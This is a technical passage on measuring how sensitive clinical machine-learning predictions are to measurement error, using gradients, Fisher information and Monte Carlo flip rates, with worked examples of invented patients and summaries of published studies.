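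Baydin and colleagues timed three methods of finding the gradient of a physics formula with 50 variables and one output. Compared with evaluating the formula once, reverse differentiation took 2.0 times as long, forward differentiation 7.7 times and finite differences 28.6 times. These multiples depend on the software and the formula. Forward differentiation takes less computation than reverse for a model with more outputs than inputs, such as one that uses ten blood values to make an hourly forecast for two days.

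### Reading rows and columns

In a Jacobian, each row belongs to an output and each column to an input. Suppose a model divides breathless patients among three diagnoses and has this Jacobian for one of them:

| Change in probability | Per 1 mmol/L of lactate | Per 1 mg/dL of creatinine |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | +0.20 | +0.10 |
| Heart failure | −0.05 | +0.15 |
| Neither | −0.15 | −0.25 |

Comparing the columns shows which input has the most influence per unit, which for sepsis is lactate. Comparing the rows shows which output responds most to the same change. Here, extra creatinine has its largest effect on the probability of "neither", which it lowers. Abe and Asai note that comparing rows is most useful when the outputs share a unit, as probabilities do. Each column in this table adds up to zero because the three probabilities always add up to one, so the column sums can be used to check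 the calculation.

Per-unit derivatives can mislead because units are arbitrary. Many laboratories report creatinine in micromoles per litre instead of mg/dL, and 1 mg/dL is about 88 micromoles per litre. Switching to micromoles therefore divides the creatinine column by about 88 without changing the model or the patient. Multiplying each column by the standard deviation of that input's measurement error removes the dependence on units. The entries then show how far an ordinary error moves each probability.

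Scaling inside the software causes a similar mistake. If the program divides lactate by its spread between patients, say 3.2 mmol/L, before passing it to the network, the network's gradient is per 3.2 mmol/L rather than per 1 mmol/L. The tester can divide the gradient by 3.2 afterwards or, more safely, differentiate the whole program with respect to the raw laboratory value.

### Two patients and one classifier

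The next example puts the pieces together. An invented model estimates the risk that a patient with an infection will need intensive care, using lactate $L$ in mmol/L and creatinine $C$ in mg/dL. Its logit is

$$s = -4 + 0.8L + 0.6C + 0.3LC.$$

The hospital calls a senior doctor when the risk is 20% or more, which corresponds to a logit of −1.386. Each measurement has an error with a standard deviation of 5% of its value. The gradient of the logit is

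$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial L} = 0.8 + 0.3C, \qquad \frac{\partial s}{\partial C} = 0.6 + 0.3L.$$

Patient A has a lactate of 2 and a creatinine of 1. His logit is −1.2 and his risk is 23%, so the hospital calls the doctor. His gradient is 1.1 for lactate and 1.2 for creatinine, and the measurement errors are 0.1 and 0.05. An ordinary lactate error therefore moves the logit by 0.11 and an ordinary creatinine error moves it by 0.06. Independent errors combine through their squares:

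$$\sigma_s \approx \sqrt{(1.1 \times 0.1)^2 + (1.2 \times 0.05)^2} = 0.125.$$

This is the law of propagation of uncertainty, which laboratories already use for measurements they calculate from other measurements. It comes from *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), the guide to measurement uncertainty by JCGM, an international metrology committee. The law is "first-order", meaning it treats the model as a straight line within the range of the errors.

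Patient A's margin is $-1.2 - (-1.386) = 0.186$, or about 1.5 standard deviations. If the errors follow a bell curve and nothing else is known about his true values, there is about a 7% chance that error-free measurements would put him below the threshold.

Patient B has a lactate of 4 and a creatinine of 2.

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | 23% | 94% |
| Logit | −1.2 | 2.8 |
| Logit gradient (lactate, creatinine) | 1.1, 1.2 | 1.4, 1.8 |
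| Measurement error (lactate, creatinine) | 0.1, 0.05 | 0.2, 0.1 |
| Resulting error in the logit | 0.125 | 0.333 |
| Margin | 0.186 | 4.186 |
| Margin in standard deviations | 1.5 | 12.6 |

B's gradient is steeper for both inputs and the error in her logit is more than twice as large, but her decision is far safer. A tester who ranked patients by gradient alone would worry about the wrong patient. The figure of 12.6 standard deviations is too extreme to convert into a believable probability, because a mislabelled tube is much more likely than assay noise to cause a wrong decision. A direct check is more convincing. If both of B's readings were double their true values, her true values would be the same as patient A's, and the hospital would still call the doctor.

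The gradient can also mislead about which input matters. Patient A's logit changes slightly faster with creatinine than with lactate, but lactate accounts for 77% of the variance in his logit because its error is twice as large. For an error in lactate alone to have caused the call, the reading would have to be 0.17 mmol/L too high, or 1.7 standard deviations. For creatinine alone, the reading would have to be 0.16 mg/dL too high, or 3.1 standard deviations.

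The chance that a second blood sample would reverse the decision is about 15%, rather than 7%, because the relevant standard deviation is $\sqrt{2}$ times larger. If the lactate and creatinine errors had a correlation of 0.5, the error in the logit would increase to 0.149 and the original 7% to about 11%.

A tester could do the same calculation with probabilities. The rate of conversion from logit to probability is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.178 for patient A, so his logit error of 0.125 becomes 2.2 percentage points. His margin of 3.1 points is then 1.4 standard deviations, and the chance of crossing the threshold is 8%. This differs slightly from the logit result because the conversion is curved between 20% and 23%, while this model is almost linear on the logit scale. For patient B the conversion rate is only 0.054, so a probability near 0 or 1 can change little even when the logit is very sensitive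 to the inputs.

With several classes, softmax converts the logits to probabilities. Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, proves that the probabilities never move more than half as far as the logits, on any of the usual measures of distance. That limit applies only to this last step, and the earlier layers can magnify a small change in the input many times over.

### An error band for a regressor

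For a regressor the calculation is shorter, because the output is already in clinical units. Suppose a model predicts a patient's systolic blood pressure after a month on a new drug, and the doctor plans to add a second drug if the prediction is above 140 mmHg. The prediction for this patient is 134. At his values it rises by 0.7 mmHg for each mmHg of today's cuff reading and by 0.4 mmHg for each kilogram of body weight. The cuff reading has a standard deviation of 6 mmHg and the weight, taken in outdoor clothes, one of 1 kg. The error in the prediction is

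$$\sigma_y \approx \sqrt{(0.7 \times 6)^2 + (0.4 \times 1)^2} = 4.2 \text{ mmHg}.$$

A 95% band extends about 1.96 standard deviations either way, from 126 to 142 mmHg. The 140 mmHg threshold lies inside the band, and there is about an 8% chance that the prediction is below it only because of noise. Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the cuff.

This band covers only the errors in today's measurements, so it is not a forecast of the patient's actual blood pressure. If the model's predictions usually miss by 12 mmHg even when the inputs are perfect, his real pressure next month could easily be well outside 126 to 142.

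Some regressors predict several quantities in different units, such as blood pressure in mmHg and heart rate in beats per minute. The rows of the Jacobian are comparable only after the tester divides each row by a clinically important change in that output.

A straight-line approximation also becomes less reliable as measurement errors grow or the model's output curves more sharply. Li and Plebani report that laboratory medicine has no single framework for calculating uncertainty when machine learning is involved. For nonlinear models, they suggest estimating the effect of measurement error with Monte Carlo simulation, which runs the model on many randomly altered inputs.

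### Kinks in ReLU networks

Abe and Asai require every activation function to have a derivative at every point, but ReLU has none at zero, where its slope jumps from 0 to 1. They warn that their algorithm may give unexpected results there. *Towards a regularity theory for ReLU networks* (2019) reports that deep-learning programs conventionally set the derivative at that point to zero.

The convention can produce a wrong derivative even when the model as a whole is smooth. For example, $\text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(-x)$ equals $x$ for every number, so its true derivative is always 1, but the convention gives 0 at $x = 0$.

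*On Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Non-Differentiable Functions* (2020) gives counterexamples to three common arguments that networks land exactly on a kink too rarely for this to matter. *On the Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Neural Networks with Machine-Representable Parameters* (2023), however, proves that the software's derivatives are correct for most of the parameter values a computer can represent, and for more of them when the layers include bias terms, which are constants added to the weighted sums.

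That result concerns the set of possible parameters, whereas a stability check is done for one patient with the parameters fixed. Exact zeros are also common in medical records. A symptom may be coded 0, and a missing value filled with the average becomes exactly zero if the software then subtracts the average from every input. Bias terms help because they usually keep such a zero from reaching a ReLU unchanged.

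A kink near the patient's values is a more common problem than a kink exactly at them. The software's derivative is correct in this case, but the slope changes a short distance away. In the tiny network above, the second node switches on when lactate exceeds three times creatinine. With a creatinine of 1, the output rises by 0.5 per mmol/L of lactate below 3 and by 2.5 above it. Suppose a patient has a lactate of 2.95, measured with a 5% error. Based on the gradient, one standard deviation of extra lactate, about 0.15 mmol/L, should raise the output by 0.07. The actual rise is 0.27, because most of that step lies beyond the kink. The tester can detect this by rerunning the model with lactate one standard deviation higher and one lower, then comparing the changes in output with those calculated from the gradient.

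Any other calculation in the program whose output changes in jumps has the same effect. If the software rounds age to the nearest decade before using it, the derivative with respect to age is zero for nearly every patient, including one whose rounded age will go up tomorrow.

### Interactions between inputs

The Jacobian describes what happens when each input changes by a little, and simply adds up the effects when several change. In the infection model, the exact change in patient A's logit is

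$$\Delta s = 1.1\,\Delta L + 1.2\,\Delta C + 0.3\,\Delta L\,\Delta C.$$

The gradient contains the 1.1 and 1.2 but not the 0.3, which is the second derivative $\partial^2 s / \partial L\,\partial C$. This derivative measures how much the lactate slope changes per unit of creatinine. Because of it, the lactate slope is 1.1 for patient A, whose creatinine is 1, and 1.4 for patient B, whose creatinine is 2.

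Omitting the last term is harmless for measurement noise here, because errors of 0.1 and 0.05 make it 0.0015, about a hundredth of the standard deviation of the logit. The omission matters more for larger changes. If both values rise by 1, the gradient gives an increase of 2.3 in the logit, but the actual increase is 2.6. In another model, the interaction could account for all of the change. The logit $0.3(L-2)(C-1)$ has a gradient of zero at patient A's values and stays the same if only one input changes from there, but it changes when both do.

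Abe and Asai conclude that covering interactions requires higher-order derivatives. The table of second derivatives is called the Hessian. *Hessian-informed, Coordinate Friendly Hamiltonian Monte Carlo in Linear Time* (2026) describes building it by differentiating the gradient once for each input. A model with 20 inputs has 210 distinct second derivatives, which is manageable, but the 224-by-224 scan has about 1.26 billion. If the tester is interested in one particular combined change, such as a uniform brightening of the image, Baydin and colleagues describe how to multiply the Hessian by that single direction without building the full table, which takes much less computation.

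Second derivatives can miss interactions between inputs in ReLU networks, where kinks already cause trouble. A network built only from weights and ReLU consists of flat pieces joined at the kinks, so the second derivatives of its logit are zero wherever they exist, even if its inputs interact. The tiny network shows this at the earlier starting point, a lactate of 2 and a creatinine of 1. Raising lactate by 0.6 increases the output by 0.3, and lowering creatinine by 0.2 decreases it by 0.2. Without an interaction, the two changes together would add 0.1, but they add 0.5 because only the combination switches on the second node. A tester who calculated the Hessian at the starting point would get all zeros and miss this interaction.

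### Models other than neural networks

Abe and Asai say that their method would need to be extended for models built with other kinds of machine learning. It can handle logistic regression, which amounts to a network with a single layer. Decision trees are harder because their output changes in steps. The gradient is zero almost everywhere, even for a patient whose lactate is very close to a step, so the tester has to re-run the model on altered data instead.

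## Measuring the response of a classifier's probabilities with Fisher information

The Jacobian of a three-class model contains three rates of change for every pixel of a scan, one per class. To find the small change that would disturb the whole prediction most, a tester has to combine these rates. *Input-Dependent Fisher Information for Local Sensitivity Analysis of Medical Image Classifiers* (Sengupta and Anastasio, 2026) combines them in the input-dependent Fisher information matrix, which measures how fast all the class probabilities change together as the image moves in each direction. A direction is a pattern of changes across the pixels, such as brightening the outline of the heart while darkening the lungs. The method needs class probabilities that have derivatives, so it does not suit a decision tree or a regressor that outputs a single number.

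### From a change in probabilities to a matrix

Sengupta and Anastasio measure the change in a prediction by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the model gives class $c$ a probability of $p_c$ before a perturbation and $q_c$ after it, the divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_c p_c \log\frac{p_c}{q_c}.$$

The divergence is zero when the probabilities stay the same and grows as they move apart. For patient A from the infection model, an extra 0.1 mmol/L of lactate raises the risk of needing intensive care from 23.1% to 25.2%, and the divergence is 0.0011.

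For small perturbations there is a shortcut. Let $g_c$ be the gradient of $\log p_c$ with respect to the input. The Fisher matrix is

$$F = \sum_c p_c \, g_c g_c^\top,$$

where $g_c g_c^\top$ is the table of products of every pair of entries in $g_c$. For a small perturbation $\delta$,

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top F \delta.$$

The factor of one half comes from a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function by its value, slope and curvature at one point. The divergence is zero with no perturbation and can never be negative, so this is its minimum, where its slope is also zero. That leaves only the curvature, $F$, which Taylor's formula multiplies by a half. For patient A's extra 0.1 of lactate, the shortcut also gives 0.0011.

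The eigenvectors of $F$ are perpendicular directions, and each eigenvalue is the curvature along its eigenvector. Among all perturbations of length $\epsilon$, the one along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, $\lambda_1$, changes the probabilities most, with a divergence of about $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda_1\epsilon^2$.

The mathematics here was already known. *The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric* (Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues, 2018) uses the same matrix to build attacks on image classifiers, and *Inspecting adversarial examples using the Fisher information* (2019) uses Fisher information to rate the importance of single inputs. *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the leading eigenvector to make altered training images. Sengupta and Anastasio add a way to split a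 medical image into a part that lies along the sensitive directions and a remainder.

### One gradient per class

A retinal scan of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 inputs, so its Fisher matrix would have 4.3 billion entries. For a chest X-ray of 1024 by 1024 pixels, the number is 1.1 trillion. Sengupta and Anastasio avoid building the matrix. They put the class gradients side by side in a table $G$ whose columns are $\sqrt{p_c}\,g_c$, so that $F = GG^\top$. They then calculate the Gram matrix $K = G^\top G$, which has only one row and one column per class. If $v$ is an eigenvector of $K$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$, then

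$$F(Gv) = G(G^\top G v) = \lambda\,(Gv),$$

so $Gv$ is an eigenvector of $F$ with the same eigenvalue. For a three-class retinal model, the computer only has to analyse a 3-by-3 matrix. Nearly all the work goes into the gradients, at one backward pass per class.

Because the probabilities always add up to one, the number of non-zero eigenvalues of $F$ is at most the number of classes minus one. A three-class model therefore has at most two sensitive directions at any image, and a two-class model has at most one.

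A buyer who can only submit images and read probabilities cannot easily calculate these gradients. *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests a substitute that nudges the image both ways along random directions and keeps the largest response. For a network classifying medical images, the substitute gave an average of 0.0056, while the gradients gave 5.95. A random pattern across thousands of pixels almost never resembles the one that changes the model's probabilities most, so a low value from the substitute does not show that the model is stable.

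### The two-class case

With two classes and a logit $s$, the gradients of the log-probabilities are $(1-p)\nabla s$ and $-p\nabla s$. Putting them into the definition gives

$$F = \left[p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2\right]\nabla s\,\nabla s^\top = p(1-p)\,\nabla s\,\nabla s^\top.$$

The only sensitive direction is the logit gradient itself, and the eigenvalue is $p(1-p)$ times the sum of the squared rates in that gradient.

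| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | 23% | 94% |
| $p(1-p)$ | 0.178 | 0.054 |
| Logit gradient (lactate, creatinine) | 1.1, 1.2 | 1.4, 1.8 |
| Sum of squared rates | 2.65 | 5.20 |
| Leading eigenvalue, in laboratory units | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| Leading eigenvalue, in standard deviations of error | 0.0028 | 0.0060 |

Despite her steeper logit gradient, B has the smaller eigenvalue in laboratory units, because her $p(1-p)$ is less than a third of A's.

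The last row reverses the order of the two patients. The figures of 0.47 and 0.28 treat 1 mmol/L of lactate and 1 mg/dL of creatinine as equal steps for both patients. B's measurement errors are twice as large as A's, so an ordinary error changes her probabilities more in KL terms, although her decision is much safer than A's. Neither eigenvalue depends on the decision threshold or the sign of the perturbation, although only lower readings could cancel the call to the senior doctor for patient A.

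### Saturated probabilities

As $p$ approaches 0 or 1, the factor $p(1-p)$ approaches zero and can hide a steep logit. This effect is saturation, and it makes a confident classifier look stable. It is not confined to two classes. The largest eigenvalue is at most twice the largest $p_k(1-p_k)$ of any class $k$, multiplied by the square of the most that the logits can move per unit of input. (The theorem that Zhang and colleagues print omits the "twice", which some two-class models need.)

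Zhang and colleagues interpret high confidence as a sign of "a stable and robust region", which is right for patient B, but confidence can also come from the scale of the logits. Suppose a model gives a scan a logit of 1, which is a probability of 73%, the threshold is 50%, and the logit gradient has a length of 1. The eigenvalue is then 0.197. If every logit is multiplied by 10, the scan's probability rises to 99.995% and its eigenvalue falls to 0.0045, about 43 times smaller. But every patient stays on the same side of the threshold, and the same perturbations change the decision as before. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) describes a defence that made networks appear robust in much this way, until attackers worked from the logits and succeeded almost every time.

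The results of Zhang and colleagues hint at saturation in one network, VGG16. On a benchmark of small everyday photographs, its leading eigenvalue averaged 0.09, compared with 0.61 to 2.18 for three other networks. If the eigenvalues for all images had been near 0.09, their reciprocals would have averaged about 11. The average was 97,686, so some images must have had eigenvalues extremely close to zero. VGG16 was harder to attack than the others, but an attack limited to 8/255 per pixel still succeeded on 56% of images.

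When a probability is close to 0 or 1, the tester should inspect the logit and compare its margin with the logit error caused by the measurements. Multiplying all the logits by 10 does not affect this comparison, because the margin and the error both grow tenfold.

With several classes, the quantity to inspect is the difference between the predicted class's logit and another class's. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, show why a single logit can mislead. Adding the same quantity to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, even if that quantity varies with the image. Two networks can thus give identical probabilities for every patient while their "sepsis" logits have quite different gradients. Subtracting one logit from another cancels the added quantity. The added quantity doesn't affect the Fisher matrix either,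 since the matrix depends only on the probabilities.

### What the split adds to a gradient map

To split an image $x$, Sengupta and Anastasio project it onto the sensitive directions. With two classes there is one such direction, $u$, which is the logit gradient scaled to a length of 1. The sensitive component is

$$x_{\text{sens}} = (u \cdot x)\,u,$$

and the remainder is $x - x_{\text{sens}}$. With more classes, they include as many directions as it takes for the eigenvalues to reach a chosen share of their total.

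For patient A, whose lactate is 2 and creatinine is 1, the sensitive component has a lactate of 1.41 and a creatinine of 1.54, and the remainder has a lactate of 0.59 and a creatinine of −0.54. The two parts are geometric constructions rather than patient measurements, since creatinine can't be negative.

A plain gradient map shows how strongly the logit responds to each pixel. In a two-class model, the sensitive component is the same map multiplied by one number, so the pixels keep the same order of importance and the picture adds almost no new information. The multiplier also depends on which brightness the software treats as zero. If a program subtracts a constant from every pixel and the network's first layer compensates, the multiplier changes even though the model's response stays the same.

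For two classes, the method adds only the eigenvalue, which has the weaknesses already described. The case for using it is stronger with three or more classes, because it then combines the gradients of all the classes, weighted by their probabilities.

### Experiments on scans

Sengupta and Anastasio tested the method on three tasks. In the first, the models sorted cross-sections of the retina, produced by optical coherence tomography (OCT), into normal, drusen (deposits under the retina) and abnormal new blood vessels. The second was to detect an enlarged heart on chest X-rays. For the third, a simulated MRI task, they inserted a faint spot into the white matter of some brain scans. They trained two standard image networks, VGG16 and ResNet18, ten times each from different random starts.

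| Task | Classes | Test images | Precision, VGG16 | Precision, ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal OCT | 3 | 300 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Chest X-ray | 2 | 140 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Simulated MRI | 2 | 1,113 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

In example MRI images with a spot at a known position, the sensitive component of a small three-layer network was concentrated around the spot.

In the main test, Sengupta and Anastasio replaced 1%, 2% or 3% of the pixels with random noise. One version replaced the pixels with the largest values in the sensitive component, and the other replaced those with the smallest values in the remainder. They then divided each network's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, in the second version by its score in the first. A high ratio means that noise on the "sensitive" pixels lowered the score more. They repeated this with six methods that map the important parts of an image: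 DeepSHAP, GradCAM, GradCAM++, ScoreCAM, XGradCAM and EigenCAM. The Fisher method had the highest ratio for every task and network.

This supports the claim that the sensitive pixels matter to the network, but it is weak evidence for Fisher information in particular. None of the six competing methods is a plain gradient map, which would have picked exactly the same "sensitive" pixels on the X-ray and MRI tasks.

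The comparison also treated the methods differently. For the six competitors, both sets of pixels came from one map, while the Fisher method took its harmless pixels from the remainder. Removing one direction from an image with a million pixels probably changes its appearance little, so the smallest values in the remainder may be pixels with a brightness near zero, such as black background. Noise there might do little damage regardless of how good the method is.

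Noise can also change a prediction simply by making the image unlike the training data. In *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025) altered randomly chosen pixels in everyday photographs and found that the predicted class could change while most of the picture was still visible. Such tests tended to favour a method with scattered maps, and gradient maps are often scattered too. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) removed parts of breast MRI images in order of supposed importance and averaged the classifier's confidence along the way, so a lower score is better. The results depended heavily on how the parts were removed. With black patches, random order scored 0.355 and the mapping methods 0.346 to 0.358. When the network ignored the patches instead, random order scored 0.512 and the methods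 0.336 to 0.417. Adding noise to randomly chosen pixels for comparison would have shown how much of the damage in Sengupta and Anastasio's test came from the noise alone.

In their other test, Sengupta and Anastasio altered each image slightly in the direction that most increases the network's error, and correlated the maps from before and after. The sensitive component had the lowest correlation of all the methods, close to zero for OCT and X-rays. They expected a measure of local sensitivity to respond to such a change, and they caution that a low correlation does not show that the map is faithful to the model's reasoning. The low correlation also suggests a limit on the method, because if the sensitive direction changes completely after a small alteration, the matrix calculated at the original image does not describe the model even at the altered image. However, averaging may explain part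 of the result. In a two-class model, the map reverses if the multiplier $u \cdot x$ changes sign, and strong positive and negative correlations would then average out near zero.

### Reading the maps

The sensitive component of an image comes from ranking directions by how much small changes along them affect the classifier's probabilities for that image. Sengupta and Anastasio warn that this component does not outline the relevant anatomy or show what caused the prediction. The remainder of the image can include pixels inside a diseased area, because the model may respond only weakly to small changes there.

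The map depends on the model. VGG16 and ResNet18 detected enlarged hearts about equally well, but in the example X-rays VGG16's sensitive component was concentrated near the borders of the heart and ResNet18's was more spread out. Sengupta and Anastasio do not take this as evidence that VGG16 uses more appropriate features. The maps are also averages over ten trained copies of each network, and the map for the single copy a hospital has may look different.

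Plain gradient maps vary in the same way. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) compared the maps of two network designs trained to detect collapsed lungs. The gradient maps had a similarity of 0.169, where 1 means identical. All eight mapping methods in the study failed at least one test.

A plausible map may not help to identify wrong predictions either. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) examined 303,768 decisions by each of two networks, using established mapping methods rather than the Fisher one. At the training hospital, they calibrated an error detector that used the model's confidence. Adding a measure of how closely the map focused on the chest never improved the detector's area under the curve by more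 than 0.011, either at that hospital or at two external sites. At the site in Hanoi, 57% of one network's positive findings were wrong. Keeping only the half with the largest margins reduced this to 42%, while keeping the half with the most chest-focused maps reduced it to 50%.

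## Re-running the model on altered copies of a patient's data

A hospital that can only submit data to a model and read its outputs can still estimate how often measurement error would change a patient's decision. It makes many slightly altered copies of the patient's record, runs the model on each one and counts how often the decision changes. This method needs no derivatives, so it works for decision trees as well as neural networks. It also measures the effect of realistic errors directly, without assuming that the model's output changes linearly with its inputs.

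### The procedure, applied to patient A

The tester chooses a distribution for the errors in the patient's inputs, based on how much those measurements vary, and then follows four steps:

1. Draw a random error for every input and add it to the recorded value. If two errors are correlated, draw them together.
2. Update any values calculated from the altered ones, and run the complete program.
3. Record the output and whether the decision differs from the original.
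4. Repeat many times. Report the spread of the outputs, the patient's flip rate (the share of draws that change the decision) and a confidence interval for that rate.

Patient A from the infection model has a lactate of 2, a creatinine of 1 and a risk of 23%. The errors in the two measurements have standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.05. In 95% of the altered copies, his risk is between about 19% and 28%. In about 7%, it falls below 20%, the threshold at which the hospital calls a senior doctor. The gradient estimate was also 7%.

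The count varies from one batch of draws to the next, so a small batch gives only a rough estimate.

| Draws | Flips | 95% confidence interval for the flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 | 2.9% to 13.9% |
| 1,000 | 70 | 5.5% to 8.8% |
| 10,000 | 700 | 6.5% to 7.5% |

If there are no flips at all, the tester can still calculate an upper limit. With a true flip rate of $p$, the chance of $n$ draws without a flip is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest flip rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

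$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The shortcut $3/n$, known as the rule of three, gives a limit of 1% for 300 draws. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes its use in drug safety when nobody in a trial has had a particular side effect. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends a formula that allows other confidence levels. At 99% confidence, a 1% limit requires 459 clean draws.

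A short run can easily miss the problem. Twenty draws would produce no flips for patient A about one time in four, and even with no flips in 20 draws, the upper limit on the flip rate is still 14%.

A clean result also depends on the chosen error distribution. It shows that few draws from that distribution would change the decision, but a rare combination of errors still could. The confidence interval covers only chance variation in the draws. If the assays' coefficient of variation (CV) is really 6% instead of 5%, patient A's flip rate is 11%, and running a million draws at 5% would not reveal this.

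*Analytical Validation of a Serum Biomarker Signature* applies the procedure to a blood test for early pancreatic cancer that combines five markers. The developers simulated 1,000 copies of each patient's measurements, moving every marker up or down in proportion to its assay's coefficient of variation, and recalculated the score for each copy. They call the share of copies that keep the original class "confidence" and the share that cross the cut-off "diagnostic uncertainty". "Confidence" is easy to mistake for accuracy, which the simulation did not evaluate. The simulation also left out variation within the patient.

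### Where the gradient gives the wrong answer

A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions and gives the same risk to every patient who reaches the same end point. Suppose a tree gives patient A a risk of 15% if his lactate is below 2.05 and 26% if it is above. An error with a standard deviation of 0.1 takes his reading of 2.0 over the split in 31% of draws, and each time the decision changes. The gradient at 2.0 is zero, so it does not show this instability. Finite differences are also unreliable here, because they give zero if the step stops short of 2.05 and an enormous rate if a tiny step happens to cross it.

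Boosted trees, such as those built by the widely used program XGBoost, add up the outputs of many small trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. The total stays constant between jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

Neural networks have useful gradients, but a realistic input error can extend past a kink, where the gradient changes. This happened in the tiny ReLU network for the patient with a lactate of 2.95, whose output is 2.475. If the decision threshold were 2.7, the chance of crossing it estimated from the gradient would be about 0.1%, but the true chance is 19%. Re-running the model on a few hundred randomly altered copies of the patient's data would make this difference obvious.

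Some preprocessing steps, such as converting creatinine into a stage of kidney disease or looking up a diagnosis code in a table, also have no useful derivative. Re-running the complete program includes these steps in the check.

### Real-world robustness

Scher and Trügler (2022), in *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, give this kind of check a formal definition. Let $x$ be the patient's input, $f(x)$ the predicted class and $\delta$ a random perturbation. The "real-world robustness" of the prediction is

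$$P_r = 1 - P\big(f(x+\delta) \neq f(x)\big),$$

which is one minus the patient's flip rate. For patient A it is 93%. The distribution of $\delta$ can differ from patient to patient, for example because a sensor is noisier at high values, and choosing it requires expert knowledge of the application.

The definition does not use the training data. Scher and Trügler start from a finished classifier, which they note could even be a set of rules written by hand. The definition also does not depend on whether the original prediction was correct, so the measure can be used before anyone knows the right answer.

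For categorical inputs, they suggest a table of the probabilities that each category changes into each of the others. They describe this table as symmetric, but errors in medical records often are not. A clerk is probably more likely to record an ex-smoker as a non-smoker than the other way round. For a regressor, they count the output as changed if it moves by more than a chosen tolerance. In the earlier blood pressure example, measurement error gave the prediction a standard deviation of 4.2 mmHg, so with a tolerance of 5 mmHg about 24% of draws would count as changes.

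Scher and Trügler distinguish their measure from adversarial robustness, which is often defined as the distance from an input to the nearest one that gets a different class. An attacker would look for that nearest point, but accidental errors go in all directions, some more likely than others. Suppose a tree calls the doctor only if lactate and creatinine are both above their cut-offs. One patient is above both cut-offs by one standard deviation of the measurement error. Another is above the lactate cut-off by the same amount but far above the creatinine one. Both patients are equally far from the nearest change of decision. With independent errors, however, the first patient's flip rate is 29% and the second's is 16%, because the first can fall below either cut-off.

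They compared the two measures on a random forest that classifies flowers and a neural network that classifies radar signals, using 10,000 draws for each case. The measures ranked some cases differently. Changing the assumed correlations between errors changed the results for the flowers but made little difference for the radar signals.

In their most realistic test, Scher and Trügler used a model to predict fog at Graz airport from 10 weather variables. The weather data include 10 alternative reconstructions of each hour, which they used to estimate the size and correlation of the errors. Many predictions almost never changed, and none had a flip rate above 50%. Ten reconstructions are barely enough for these estimates, because at least one combination of the 10 variables will appear to have no error. A hospital that estimated correlations from a few repeat blood samples would have the same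 problem.

### What becomes costly with many inputs

The number of draws needed to estimate the flip rate does not depend on the number of inputs. By the rule of three, 300 draws without a flip give the same 1% upper limit for a chest X-ray as for two blood values. Scher and Trügler warn that their method is suitable only for models with few inputs, because exploring the whole region around a patient takes a huge number of draws when there are many inputs. Estimating the flip rate does not require exploring the whole region, and in their own radar test, with 32 inputs, repeated batches of 10,000 draws gave almost identical results.

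Describing the errors is the harder part. For 20 laboratory values, the tester needs 20 standard deviations and 190 correlations. For a scan of 224 by 224 pixels, the total is about 1.26 billion numbers, so the tester has to use a simple description of noise, blur or scanner differences instead, and that description may be wrong. Scher and Trügler suggest varying only the main patterns in the data but note that this would leave out white noise.

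Random draws are also likely to miss rare failures. If only one in a million error patterns changes the decision, 300 draws will almost certainly miss it. Checking for such rare patterns requires a deliberate search or a mathematical guarantee.

### RISED and its average over patients

Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *RISED*, turn repeated runs into a pass-or-fail test for models that make yes-or-no decisions. They apply one perturbation to every patient in a test set and calculate the "perturbation flip rate", the share of patients whose decision changes. Averaging this over all the perturbations gives the "perturbation sensitivity score". A model passes if the 95% confidence interval for the score is entirely below 5%, and fails if it is entirely above. (The framework also has a test called "Sensitivity", but that one moves the decision threshold and leaves the patients' data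 alone.)

The check is meant to use clinically equivalent encodings, which are different ways of recording the same facts, such as a more or less specific diagnosis code, or glucose in mmol/L instead of mg/dL. If the output changes, the cause is the way the facts were recorded, not the patient's health. However, Bellibatlu and colleagues describe cruder perturbations for their synthetic patients. Two add Gaussian noise and two multiply age by 1.05 or 1.06. Multiplying by 1.05 turns a 60-year-old into a 63-year-old, whose risk may really be higher, so a change in the model's output is not necessarily an error.

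They applied the test to XGBoost models on seven datasets:

| Outcome and data | Test patients | Area under the curve | Average flip rate (95% interval) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse event, synthetic patients | 2,000 | 0.961 | 6.4% (5.8–7.0) | Fail |
| Heart disease, 1989 dataset | 61 | 0.867 | 7.8% (4.1–12.3) | Inconclusive |
| Readmission, diabetes patients in US hospitals | 19,899 | 0.636 | 0.04% (0.02–0.06) | Pass |
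| Heart disease, 2024 US interview survey | 1,950 | 0.836 | 1.1% (0.8–1.5) | Pass |
| Diabetes, 2023 US interview survey | 5,423 | 0.839 | 1.7% (1.4–1.9) | Pass |
| Diabetes, 2021–2023 US survey with blood tests | 820 | 0.964 | 2.7% (2.0–3.3) | Pass |
| Heart disease, 2024 US telephone survey | 8,978 | 0.767 | 3.6% (3.3–3.9) | Pass |

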